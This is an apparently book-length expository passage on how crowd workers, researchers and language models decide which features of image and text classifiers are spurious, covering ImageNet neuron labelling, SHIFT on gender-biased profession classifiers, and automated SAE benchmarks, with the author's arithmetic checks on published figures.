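The totals don't show how many votes were close. Singla and Feizi print the reasons workers gave for two features, the legs of a barn spider and the feathers of a ruffed grouse. All five workers agreed on both, but these are easy cases. Singla and Feizi also released the workers' anonymised answers, so anyone should be able to count the split votes.

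The split votes could matter a great deal. To illustrate with invented error rates, if about 4,400 of the 5,000 pairs really are core by the researchers' definition, and each worker independently gets such a pair wrong 10% of the time, a majority of five would be wrong in 0.9% of cases, or about 38 pairs. At a 20% error rate, the majority would be wrong in 5.8% of cases, or about 255 pairs, a large part of the 630. Real mistakes would be less independent, because all the workers saw the same heatmaps and examples.

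The number of judgements collected in the first study is uncertain. Five workers for each of 1,160 pairs makes 5,800 judgements, but the reported workload of 205 workers with an average of 5.66 tasks each makes only about 1,160. Either the average is wrong or it counts something other than single judgements. The workload in the 2022 study fits its design, since 137 workers with an average of 140.15 tasks each makes about 19,200 judgements, or five for each of the 3,840 new pairs. Those 137 workers therefore supplied more than three-quarters of the verdicts on ImageNet.

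### What the second round of questions checked

The workers had seen only five photographs per neuron, but the researchers wanted to mark core and spurious regions in many more. They needed to know whether a neuron that responded to water in the top five photographs would also respond to water in lower-ranked ones.

For each pair of a class and a neuron, Singla and colleagues took the 260 photographs of the class that activated the neuron most, showed workers heatmaps for 15 of them, and asked whether the heatmaps all focused on the same attribute. The workers confirmed this for 4,216 of the 4,370 core pairs (96.48%) and 547 of the 630 spurious pairs (86.83%). According to the paper's main text, confirmation required a majority of the five workers, but according to an appendix it required at least four.

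This check tests the description, and it shows that most neurons respond to one consistent thing. Nobody reconsidered whether that thing was spurious. If the researchers had kept the pilot's definition, the neurons that respond to dogs' limbs would have received the opposite verdict and still passed this check just as easily.

About 13% of the spurious pairs failed the check, against 3.5% of the core pairs, so the features that an engineer repairing the model would want to delete have the less reliable descriptions. Singla and Feizi got a better result for spurious features in 2021, with 152 of 160 confirmed, but they used only the top 65 photographs for each neuron. Descriptions may well become less accurate as a neuron's activation falls.

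### Testing models with the verdicts

Singla and Feizi used the workers' verdicts to test models by adding random noise to parts of a photograph. If a model doesn't use a region, noise there shouldn't affect its answer. They defined core accuracy as a model's accuracy when noise covers the spurious regions, and spurious accuracy as its accuracy when noise covers the core regions. A model that recognises objects by the right features should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

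The most striking example was the class "drake", a male duck. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of these images correctly. Adding noise over a spurious region, such as the water, reduced this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it over a core region, such as the head, reduced it by no more than 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise over at least one spurious feature reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise over some core feature. Across all classes, four ordinary models lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core ones.

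Backgrounds are often larger than heads, so adding noise to the background may simply add more noise in total. Singla and Feizi therefore repeated the comparison for some classes with stronger noise on the smaller regions, so that the total amount was about the same. They report similar trends, but their figures are more mixed. The drake result held, with losses of 41.5 and 46.2 points for the two spurious features and at most 16.9 for the core ones. For the jacamar, a tropical bird, the order reversed, with a loss of 38.5 points for the core feature and 21.5 for the spurious one. The order also reversed for the house finch and the coucal. For these three classes, the original result seems to have come mainly from the size of the region.

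Singla and colleagues changed the measure in 2022 because the two accuracies had been calculated on different sets of images, and because the spurious and core regions, both taken from blurry heatmaps, sometimes overlapped. Instead, they enlarged the core region slightly and treated everything outside it as spurious. This can't be done for the 15 classes without any core features, so the revised test leaves out the classes that the workers judged most harshly.

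They also introduced relative core sensitivity, which corrects for the fact that some models cope better with any kind of noise. Write C for core accuracy, S for spurious accuracy and A for the average of the two, all as fractions:

relative core sensitivity = (C − S) / (2 × the smaller of A and 1 − A)

The denominator is the largest gap that a model with that average could have. Among the 42 models tested, an ordinary ResNet-50 had C = 0.845 and S = 0.576, a gap of 0.269 out of a possible 0.579, which gives 0.46. DeiT-B/16, a transformer (a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), had C = 0.946 and S = 0.916, a gap of 0.030 out of a possible 0.138, which gives 0.22.

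Transformers scored 0.23 on average, and convolutional networks, the older type that includes ResNet-50, scored 0.41. Singla and colleagues inferred that transformers rely more on spurious features. The evidence for this is fairly weak. DeiT-B/16 was still right 91.6% of the time when noise covered the core region, so the noise can't have obscured much, and the model's low score depends on a gap of three percentage points. The researchers say stronger claims would need more detailed experiments. The ranking also covers only models available in 2022.

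Ordinary accuracy poorly predicted core accuracy in this test. Two convolutional networks, EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4, had almost the same accuracy on clean images (87.2% and 87.6%), but their core accuracies were 91.2% and 81.9%. EfficientNet-B4 was more accurate with noise around the object than without it.

### Training on the regions that workers approved

Singla and colleagues' training with noise outside the core regions, which they call Core Risk Minimization, relies on the same verdicts. Let x be an image, c a mask that is 1 on core pixels and 0 elsewhere, and z random noise. The model trains on

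x* = x + (1 − c)z

Training adds noise only to pixels outside the core region, which encourages predictions based on the core. Where the core region was unknown, the researchers set c to 1 everywhere and trained as usual. This was meant for cases like the matchstick, where the core feature may be out of view. They tested the noise and the penalty on sensitivity outside the core separately and together. The results below are averages over four runs.

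| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| Noise outside the core, in about half the batches | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% |
| Penalty only | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% |
| Noise and penalty | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

The training and the test use the same kind of noise, and their masks come from the same neurons and votes. Some of the 12-point gain in core accuracy therefore comes from the similarity between training and test. The experiment shows that a model can learn to follow the workers' verdicts, but it would have worked in much the same way if some of those verdicts had been wrong.

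### Sorting real photographs instead

Another drawback of adding noise is that it produces images unlike anything the models saw in training. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using the same 5,000 verdicts to sort unaltered photographs. For each photograph, they took the activation of every neuron that workers had called spurious for its class, measured how many standard deviations it was above or below the class average, and averaged the results. They called this number spuriosity. For example, photographs of otters in rippling water score high, while those of otters on land score low.

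Wang and colleagues then compared each model's accuracy on the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring validation photographs of each class. All 89 models did worse without the spurious cues, by 10 to 30 percentage points. This "spurious gap" varied about three times as much between classes as between models, and models tended to have large gaps on the same classes (the average correlation between two models was 0.69). They concluded that the training data matters much more than the type of model. This also makes it more reasonable to apply verdicts about one robust ResNet-50 to other models.

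The noise test and the photograph test gave conflicting results for CLIP, a family of models that match images to written descriptions. In the noise test, CLIP transformers without further training on ImageNet had the lowest relative core sensitivity of any group, which suggests heavy reliance on spurious features. On real photographs, CLIP models without that training did better on images lacking the spurious cues than the trend for other models would predict. Both tests depend on the same votes, so the conflict must come from how the researchers measured reliance. The photographs seem the better guide, since a deployed model is more likely to be given an image of an otter on land than one of an otter surrounded by artificial noise.

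In 15.7% of the classes with spurious features, the accuracy gap was negative, meaning that models did worse when the cue was present. For "car wheel", where the spurious cue is the body of a car, average accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the photographs with the strongest cue. Many of these photographs show a whole car and could just as well have a different label. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the photographs with the strongest cues contained several objects that ImageNet has classes for, compared with 8% of those with the weakest. The workers were right that a car body is not part of a wheel, but predicting "car" for such a photograph is not much of a mistake.

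Wang and colleagues also used the ranking to repair five models. They retrained only the final layer, using the 100 training photographs with the lowest spuriosity in each of the 357 classes. This reduced the spurious gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on random photographs from the same classes did not close the gap. The repair did not require deleting any neurons, so a neuron that was spurious for one class remained available to the others.

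### A second labelling by researchers

Neuhaus and colleagues labelled ImageNet again in 2022, but looked only for harmful spurious features, meaning cues that are enough to make the model name a class when the object isn't there. A feeder would count if the model labelled a photo of an empty feeder "hummingbird", but not if it only made the model slightly more confident about a hummingbird that was in the photo.

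Their candidates were directions instead of single neurons. For each class, they multiplied the last-layer activations by the class weights and found the directions along which the training photographs differed most. They then altered a plain grey image to increase one direction's contribution to the class score. If the result looked like a feeder with no bird, and the model confidently classified it as a hummingbird, the feeder alone was probably enough to produce that classification. A human judge then reviewed the ten directions per class that gave the most confident results.

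A machine learning researcher judged the directions, marking one as spurious only if the generated image mainly showed something outside the class, the five most activating photographs consistently showed it too, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours for all of ImageNet. Collecting 25 crowd judgements per class at 45 seconds each would take nearly 19 minutes per class. The researcher marked 337 directions, and a second person checked them and removed 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes. The second check could catch directions marked by mistake, but not ones the researcher had missed.

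These 322 features can't be compared directly with the crowd's 630, because their definition of spurious was stricter and the judge saw ten candidates per class instead of five. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore applied their method to the robust model from the crowd study and looked at the top five directions. Using the workers' looser criteria, they report finding more spurious features than the workers had. One was the hummingbird feeder. The five neurons the workers saw for "hummingbird" mostly picked out similar groups of photographs, and none revealed the feeder, although it is visible in about 15% of the class's training images.

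Freight cars are an even clearer example, because the crowd workers' form gave graffiti on a freight car as an example of a separate object, leaving no doubt that workers would call it spurious. Yet the crowd study found no spurious feature for freight cars, while Neuhaus and colleagues found that models label pictures of graffiti as freight cars. Probably no neuron for graffiti ranked in the top five. For both classes, the outcome seems to have depended on the ranking formula, since the workers never got to vote on the feature.

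Neuhaus and colleagues also tested their verdicts on real photographs. For each of 100 of their features, they collected 75 photographs that contained the cue but not the object, and two people checked every photograph. This avoids arguments about whether a feeder is part of the concept of a hummingbird, because "hummingbird" is the wrong answer for a photograph with no hummingbird in it. The test is less useful for weaker cues, which may influence a model's answer without being enough to produce it on their own.

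The researchers scored each model by how often it gave a higher class probability to a real photograph of the class than to a photograph with only the cue. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The crowd study's robust model scored 0.651, while the best ordinary model listed that was trained only on standard ImageNet data scored 0.882. These scores are somewhat pessimistic because the researchers kept only photographs that had fooled at least two of four chosen classifiers.

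Their repair, SpuFix, subtracts a spurious direction's contribution from the score of the affected class only, and only when that contribution is positive. It raised their own robust model's test score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Part of that improvement was to be expected, because they had found most of the test photographs by searching for images on which those same directions contributed most. The gains were much smaller when they transferred the repair to stronger models. The best ordinary model improved from 0.882 to 0.907 with no loss of accuracy.

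## How do researchers decide which features of a language model to remove?

The researchers who design an experiment often judge a language model's features themselves. A prominent example is SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a repair method that Marks and colleagues tested on biographies of professors and nurses. A person looks through the features that a classifier relies on, decides which are irrelevant to its task, and ablates them. In the main experiment, this removed almost all of the classifier's dependence on gender. However, the judges knew beforehand that gender was the problem, and critics later got similar results by deleting words such as "she" from the training data.

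### A classifier trained on male professors and female nurses

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a 2019 dataset by De-Arteaga and colleagues that records each person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained their classifier only on male professors (labelled 0) and female nurses (labelled 1). They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

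The classifier is a small addition to Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters. Pythia-70M turns each token of a biography into a list of activations. The researchers took these lists from the second-to-last layer and averaged them over all the tokens, which gives a single list x for the whole biography. The classifier then calculates

P(nurse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + c))

Here w·x is the sum of the entries of x, each multiplied by its own weight, and c is a constant. Training adjusted only the weights and c. Pythia-70M had already learned to represent gender and profession from ordinary text, so this training only determined how much each affected the result. The averaging may have helped gender to dominate, because "she" or "her" can appear in every sentence of a biography and "nurse" only once.

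Some arithmetic on the test results shows how the classifier behaved. Let A be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, who match the training data, and D its accuracy on male nurses and female professors, who don't. If the classifier correctly calls a man a nurse, that counts as a mistake about gender, because in training the label for "nurse" was also the label for "woman". So

accuracy for profession = (A + D) / 2

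accuracy for gender = (A + 1 − D) / 2

The original classifier scored 61.9% for profession and 87.4% for gender, which gives A = 99.3% and D = 24.5%. It was nearly perfect on the kinds of people it had seen in training, but it mistook about three-quarters of the male nurses for professors and about three-quarters of the female professors for nurses.

### From half a million features to 67

SHIFT needs SAEs for the language model, so Marks and colleagues trained three for each of Pythia-70M's six layers and one for the embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that the model first assigns to tokens. Sixteen of these cover the part of the model that feeds the classifier. Each has 32,768 features, for a total of more than 500,000, although many rarely or never activate.

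The researchers ranked the features by their indirect effect on m, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, which they estimated from the slope of m. If f is the strength of a feature on some biography, a quick estimate is

IE ≈ −f × (slope of m at f)

This treats the slope as constant from the feature's present strength down to zero. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find slopes, gives the slopes for all the features at once.

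The estimate can be far too low when the classifier is already confident, because m is then almost flat. For example, the signature feature in the shop's email classifier has a strength of 3, and ablating it lowers the probability of "complaint" from 0.95 to 0.60, a true effect of 0.46. If the feature's contribution to the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), is proportional to its strength, the slope at strength 3 gives an estimate of only 0.13.

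A slower method averages the slope at ten strengths:

IE ≈ −f × (average slope of m at 0, 0.1f, 0.2f, …, 0.9f)

For the signature feature this gives 0.51, much closer to the true value. The paper's formula gives the sum of the ten slopes, which must be divided by ten to estimate the effect. Marks and colleagues found that the quick estimate was usually accurate but too low in the earliest parts of the model, so they used the slower estimate.

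They then added up each feature's effects over all the tokens in a biography, averaged these totals over the biographies, and kept every feature whose average was above 0.1 or below -0.1. That left 67 features. In *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, a blog post about the experiment, Marks (2024) called the cut-off "arbitrary". The ranking used only the ambiguous biographies, so it could not separate features for gender from features for profession, and a person had to do that.

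### What the judges saw

For each of the 67 features, the judges read passages from The Pile, a large collection of general text, rather than from the biographies. They also saw how ablating the feature changed Pythia-70M's next-word probabilities. A judge could therefore see that a feature made "husband" more likely, but had to infer how it affected the choice between "professor" and "nurse".

Marks and colleagues judged 55 features irrelevant to the task and kept 12. Many of the features in the circuit detected gendered pronouns or names. A few carried information about profession, such as one that responded to passages about science and academia.

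The researchers tried to judge neurons the same way and gave up. One neuron was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and even more active on any token with capital letters or numbers. They could not tell whether it would contribute more to gender or to profession, and nearly all the other neurons were just as unclear.

A commenter on Marks's post questioned whether the judges had worked without disambiguating data. The Pile presumably contains texts about male nurses and female professors, which could have helped the judges see that a pronoun feature tracks gender rather than profession. Marks replied that he would expect to interpret the features about as well from the ambiguous biographies alone. With only those biographies, nobody could strictly rule out that a feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he thought that hypothesis a bit crazy. He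 is probably right about pronouns, though he accepted that such hypotheses might be harder to dismiss in larger models with subtler behaviour.

### Who the judges were

Marks and colleagues describe the judging only briefly. They write that "we" interpreted and judged the features, so the judges were presumably some of the paper's authors. They do not report how many people looked at each feature, whether a second person checked the verdicts, or how they handled borderline cases. They give reasons for two easy verdicts, on the features for female-related words and for nursing words.

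Outside machine learning researchers scored some of the features for interpretability, described each one in words and rated how complex its meaning was, but nobody asked them whether a profession classifier should use it. Their descriptions often gave the topic of a passage but missed the grammar, such as "text about politics" for a feature that might respond to plural nouns. Someone choosing which features to remove could make the same mistake, describe a feature for female pronouns in medical writing as "text about hospitals", and keep it.

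The missing details matter because the researchers claim that SHIFT can remove an unintended cue without anyone knowing in advance what the cue is. In this experiment, the researchers knew the cue was gender, because they had chosen a dataset with gender labels and built a training set in which gender matched profession perfectly. They don't mention trying to hide this from whoever judged the features. A judge who knows that gender is the problem only has to recognise gender, which is much easier than working out from scratch what a classifier of professors and nurses should ignore.

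Someone who knew only that the classifier was meant to tell professors from nurses would probably also have objected to dozens of features for "he", "she" and women's names. But the experiment didn't test that, and this example would be a poor guide to cues that are harder to spot. The team later acknowledged that descriptions of features may vary between annotators and with the task.

The judges also needed a rule for features they couldn't interpret. When the team later repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model, some features were active mainly on the marker that opens every text. These features can have large effects on the model's output, but nobody could say what they meant. The team left them out of the judging and did not ablate them, so they stayed in the model, as did the features the judges decided to keep.

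### What removing the 55 features achieved

The researchers set the 55 features to zero and ran the classifier on the balanced set. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier's weights on the same ambiguous biographies, with the features still set to zero. The table compares the results with those of several alternatives. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession. The last two columns, A and D, are calculated from the first two.

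| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Groups that match training (A) | Other groups (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 93.4% | 73.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
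| Feature skyline | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 92.8% | 84.2% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% for gender on this set, and SHIFT came close to that. The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set with the correct profession labels, data that SHIFT doesn't have. SHIFT with retraining matched the oracle's overall accuracy and came within three points of it on the worst group.

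Retraining could easily have undone the repair, because the labels were still ambiguous. If the judges had missed an important gender feature, the new weights could have used it without increasing the training loss. Instead, accuracy for gender fell slightly, from 54.0% to 52.0%. This is good evidence that little usable information about gender was left, and it is probably the strongest result in the judges' favour.

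For the concept bottleneck, the researchers chose 20 words related to the two professions in advance, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". The classifier could use only the similarity between a biography and each of these words. A person therefore lists what the classifier may use, instead of listing what it may not use as in SHIFT. The concept bottleneck did worse than SHIFT on Pythia-70M, but on Gemma-2-2B it reached 90.2% accuracy for profession and 86.7% on the worst group, compared with 76.0% and 50.0% for SHIFT before retraining. Retraining raised SHIFT to 95.0% and 92.9%, about the same as the oracle on that model.

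It's less clear how much of the improvement came from the judges and how much from the ranking. The team later added a control that ablated randomly chosen SAE features, and accuracy for profession hardly changed (61.8%). They seem to have drawn these from all the SAEs' features, most of which have little effect on this classifier, so the control mainly confirms that the ranking found features that do affect it.

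A better test of the judges would be to ablate 55 features chosen at random from the 67. On average, about 45 of those would be ones the judges also removed, so even a random choice might do fairly well. On Gemma-2-2B the judges removed 43 of 46 features, so their contribution was to keep the other three. Removing all 46 and retraining would have shown whether keeping those three mattered, but the team doesn't report trying it.

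### Could gender labels have chosen better?

Marks and colleagues also compared their judgement with a choice made from labels, which they call the feature skyline. They measured how much each feature in the circuit contributed to accuracy for gender on the balanced set, then ablated the 55 that contributed most. This method needs gender-labelled biographies in which gender and profession are not perfectly correlated, and these aren't available in the situation that SHIFT is meant for.

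The name suggests that no choice of features could do better. Both choices reached 88.5% accuracy for profession, which the researchers took as a sign that their own judgements were highly informative. But the two choices could not have differed very much, because each removes 55 of the same 67 features, so they must have at least 43 in common.

A judge can in principle do better than the skyline. The skyline ranks features only by how much they help predict gender and ignores whether removing them makes profession predictions worse, so it will remove a feature that helps with both. It also considers features one at a time, although two features may carry the same information and matter only together. The human choice beat the skyline on worst-group accuracy, 76.0% to 62.9%.

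But that last comparison is doubtful, because the skyline's three figures don't fit together. Its scores for profession and gender imply that male nurses and female professors averaged 84.2%. If one of these groups scored 62.9%, the other would need 105.5%. The two groups that match the training data averaged 92.8%, so neither of those could have scored 62.9% either. Perhaps the researchers measured the worst group on a different sample, or one of the figures is wrong. With four groups of equal size, the skyline's worst group must have scored between 68.4% and 84.2%, so the human choice could have scored almost eight points higher than the skyline or about eight points lower.

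On Gemma-2-2B, the skyline did better than the judges before retraining, with 80.8% for profession and 56.7% on the worst group. Together, the two experiments show that a person without labels can come close to choosing as well as a method that uses them when the unintended cue is easy to recognise, but they don't show that people choose better.

Labels are much less useful when each unit mixes several concepts. In the neuron skyline, the team used the same labels to choose 55 neurons to remove, but accuracy for gender was still 73.2%. According to the team, the neurons most involved in gender also help with profession, so no choice among them would separate the two cleanly.

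### "Task-irrelevant" or "associated with gender"?

The paper calls the 55 features "task-irrelevant". A few weeks later, Marks wrote that 55 of the 67 "seem to be associated with gender". Whether a feature is irrelevant to the task is a different question from whether it is associated with gender, as the four examples in the table show. The pronoun and nursing features come from the experiment, and the other two are invented.

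| Feature responds to | Associated with gender? | Irrelevant to telling professors from nurses? |
|---|---|---|
| "she" and "her" | yes | yes |
| Names of cities | no | probably |
| "Sister" as the title of a senior nurse in Britain | yes | no |
| "RN" and "nurse" | somewhat, since most nurses are women | no |

A judge looking for gender features would remove the "Sister" feature and keep the features for city names, while a judge looking for irrelevant features would do the reverse.

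Both counts are 55, so either the two questions had the same answers for all 67 features or one of the descriptions is imprecise. The ranking makes the first possibility fairly plausible. A feature for city names does little to distinguish male professors from female nurses, so it would not usually reach the judges. Most of the features that did reach them were bound to concern gender, profession or both. The two questions would have different answers only for features like "Sister", and the researchers don't mention any such features.

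The choice of question would matter more in settings where nobody knows what the unintended cue is. Once researchers suspect gender, anyone can sort features by their association with it. Without a suspected cue, the judge can only ask whether a feature is relevant, and has to answer from an understanding of the task. The shop's managers, who couldn't agree about exclamation marks, could easily say whether a feature is associated with phones but would struggle to say whether it is relevant to complaints.

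### Was the task too easy?

Critics who reran the experiment on Pythia-70M argued that the experiment doesn't need SAEs, or much of a language model. They first split the 55 features into 10 from the embeddings and 45 from later in the model. An embedding depends only on the token, not on the words around it, so a feature there can do little more than detect particular words.

| Method | Profession | Worst group |
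|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, all 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted, classifier on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Gendered words deleted, classifier on layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |

Removing the 10 embedding features helped the worst group more than removing the other 45 combined. The critics then dropped the SAEs, deleted pronouns, possessives and titles such as "Mrs" from the ambiguous biographies, and trained a new classifier on what was left. This classifier did about as well as SHIFT with retraining when it used activations from layer 1, but it reached only 86.5% with activations from layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, so the result depends partly on the choice of layer. The critics also trained a classifier directly on another model's embeddings and still got 92.7%.

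They concluded that Bias in Bios is a poor test of SHIFT and similar methods. They did not conclude that SHIFT itself is a bad method, and they noted that later researchers had obtained promising results on harder datasets, though still in fairly artificial settings. They wanted to see a task, such as detecting deception, in which the classifier has to use something more abstract than individual words.

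One reply to the critics accepted their main point and distinguished whether the method works as intended from whether it beats simpler ones. Ablating SAE features can leave enough traces of gender for a retrained classifier to pick up. That didn't happen, so the method worked as intended, but it didn't beat simpler ones. The reply also raised the possibility that SHIFT worked only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever word deletion fails. The evidence against this is weak. With the 10 embedding features left in place, ablating the other 45 still raised accuracy on the worst group from 24.4% to 58.5%, but many of those 45 may also respond to pronouns and names.

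A person can recognise a feature for "she" from a short list of words without understanding much about the model or the task. Marks himself called the interpretability task in this experiment trivial, and expected the judging to fail on harder distinctions, such as between what is true and what clever people believe. The judges' success with gender is therefore little evidence of how well they would do with a feature whose meaning depends on context.

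Deleting words also requires judgement. Somebody had to decide that "she" and "Mrs" should go and that "nurse" should stay, and they could do so only because they already knew about gender. A list of words to delete can include only the cues its writer has thought of. SHIFT's one clear advantage over this simpler method is that a person reading through 67 features might find a cue nobody had suspected, such as a hospital's name or a style of punctuation. An experiment in which the judges didn't know the cue would show how large this advantage is.

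### Replacing the judge with labels or statistics

Some later users of SHIFT dropped the human judge, and several had a language model sort the features instead. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used labels to test SAEs they had trained further on text resembling the biographies, which should give the SAEs more features for that subject. They took the classifier from the original experiment and ranked the features in its circuit by their effect on accuracy for gender in the balanced set. They then tried removing between 1 and 200 of these features and kept the number that gave the best accuracy for profession on a separate set of labelled biographies.

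This makes the choice of features repeatable, but it requires the labelled, disambiguating data that SHIFT was designed to do without. It also makes the results hard to compare with those of a human judge. Muhamed and colleagues report that their specialised SAEs raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. Their figures for ordinary SAEs, both before and after retraining, are identical to those Marks and colleagues got from human judgement, so they were probably copied from the earlier paper. If so, the comparison changes both the SAEs and the judge, and some of the gain may come from the labels. The 88.5% is also slightly too high to fit the other results in its row. Those imply an average accuracy of 86.8% for male nurses and female professors, and the worst group's accuracy can't be above that average if the groups are equal in size.

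*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), a study of demographic bias, compares four statistical ways of choosing which features to ablate. The first lists features by attribution, which uses slopes to estimate how much a feature affects the output, much as the ranking in SHIFT does. The second lists features whose activation correlates with the demographic attribute. The third takes the features on both lists, and the fourth takes those on only the attribution list. In the professor and nurse experiment, a feature for "she" would be on both lists. A feature for nursing words would be on the attribution list, and it would also correlate strongly with gender in the ambiguous biographies, because every nurse there is a woman.

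A statistical rule of this kind would therefore need other data to tell the two features apart, and someone would still have to choose the attribute. The same study includes the link between professions and educational requirements, and its description of that link as "sometimes relevant" could not have come from a correlation.

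## Can a language model do the sorting?

A language model can rate thousands of features in the time a person needs for a few dozen, so several teams have tried one in place of the human judge. Researchers usually still set the criterion. They either name the unwanted concept or write down what the task means, and the language model compares features with what they wrote. Some automated methods use labels instead of a language model.

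### Choosing features with labels

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated SHIFT to compare SAEs. If an SAE separates gender cleanly from profession, removing its gender features should correct a biased classifier, so the size of the correction is some evidence of the SAE's quality. They weren't particularly interested in how good the judge was, and they tried one version with a language model and one without.

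The version without a language model starts with a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. The researchers train it to predict the unwanted concept, such as gender, and then score every SAE feature:

I = (v · w) × (average strength with the concept − average strength without it)

Here v is the feature's direction and w is the probe's weights. The first factor measures how strongly the feature pushes the probe towards "female", and the second measures how much more active the feature is on biographies of women. In an invented example, a feature for "she" has v · w = 0.5 and average strengths of 2.0 on women's biographies and 0.1 on men's, so it scores 0.95. A feature for full stops might push the probe just as hard, but it scores zero because it is equally active on both. The researchers ablate the features with the largest scores, positive or negative.

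This is essentially the feature skyline from the original SHIFT experiment, and it needs the same kind of gender-labelled biographies.

The result for each SAE is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieved:

score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (oracle accuracy − accuracy before)

With the original experiment's figures for Pythia-70M, that is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

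The formula doesn't determine which concept is unwanted, and Karvonen and colleagues treated each as unwanted in turn. On Pythia-70M, the biased classifier for professors and nurses relied mostly on gender, so they removed gender. On Gemma-2-2B, it relied mostly on profession, so they removed profession and counted better gender classification as success. The table gives their best results with any SAE.

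| Model | Concept removed | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | gender | 72% → 91% | 77% → 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B | profession | 86% → 65% | 64% → 83% |

Their choice was practical, because removing a signal that the classifier hardly uses would barely change its accuracy, whether the SAE was good or bad. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but the second row would hardly count as a repair of a profession classifier.

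Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, included the test in a larger benchmark as "spurious correlation removal" and ran it on more than 200 SAEs. It needs only the SAE and stored activations, so no language model reads the features. They set between 5 and 500 features to zero and mostly report results for 20, which they consider a practical number for a person to analyse. They chose zeroing because it is a demanding test. It removes the concept only if the researchers have found nearly all the features involved, whereas amplifying or reversing a few can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many more.

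### What the language-model filter adds

The other version of automated SHIFT kept the original ranking, by effect on the biased classifier, but replaced the human with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, Claude received the five passages that activated the feature most, the five tokens the feature promoted most, and four worked examples. It then rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to each listed concept, such as "gender" or "nurse". A 4 meant most of the evidence was clearly related to the concept, and a 1 meant no passage was directly related but single tokens had some distant connection. Claude's task did not include deciding whether a profession classifier should use the feature.

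Karvonen and colleagues describe two uses for these ratings. In their account of SHIFT, they ablate the features that the language model rates as unrelated to the wanted concept. Elsewhere they use the ratings to check that features chosen for a concept are related to it, and they accept any rating of 1 or more. If the wanted concept is profession and the unwanted one is gender, the two rules treat some features in opposite ways.

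| Feature responds to | Remove if unrelated to profession | Remove if related to gender |
|---|---|---|
| "she" and "her" | removed | removed |
| Names of cities | removed | kept |
| "Sister" as the title of a senior nurse | kept | removed |
| Nothing that anyone can describe | removed | kept |

The last row follows from the prompt, which tells the language model to treat a feature without a coherent description as unrelated to every concept. The first rule therefore removes features that nobody understands. The SHIFT experiment on Gemma-2-2B did the opposite and left such features in the model.

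The rule also determines the effect of a mistake. Karvonen and colleagues noticed that the language model tended to give zeros to features that were related to a concept, so they set the cut-off as low as 1 to allow for this. Under the first rule, a mistaken zero for "nurse" deletes good evidence about profession, while under the second, a mistaken zero for "gender" leaves part of the bias in place.

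To see how much the filter mattered, they computed each SAE's score with and without it. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.81, so an SAE that did well without the language model usually did well with it. The researchers therefore recommend the label-based version as a fast substitute. The correlation is little evidence of whether the language model's ratings were correct, because a filter that approved every feature would have produced a correlation of 1. The filter did change the scores, since a correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variation in the filtered scores unexplained.

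The filter did seem to matter in one case, a related test in which Karvonen and colleagues ablated the features for one class, such as one profession, and checked that only the classifier for that class got worse. Without the filter, an untrained SAE did relatively well. About 9,000 of its random features were active at once, compared with 20 to 100 in the best trained SAEs, so together they could carry a lot of information about a class without any of them meaning anything. Using a language model to check the features for meaning can detect this problem, but using labels can't, because the features really are useful for prediction.

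### Sixty ratings by hand

Direct comparisons between human and model ratings of the same features are hard to find. Karvonen and colleagues made a small one. They rated 60 examples by hand, looked at where the language model disagreed, and revised the prompt. Afterwards, agreement measured by Cohen's κ was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The measure corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

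A κ of 0 is what chance would give, and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers treated anything above 0.4 as reasonable.

These values allow for a lot of disagreement. Suppose the person and the language model each label 30% of the features as related to gender. They would then agree on 58% by chance. A κ of 0.44 would mean they agreed on about 76%, leaving 14 disputes among the 60 examples. For profession, the same assumption gives 82% agreement and about 11 disputes.

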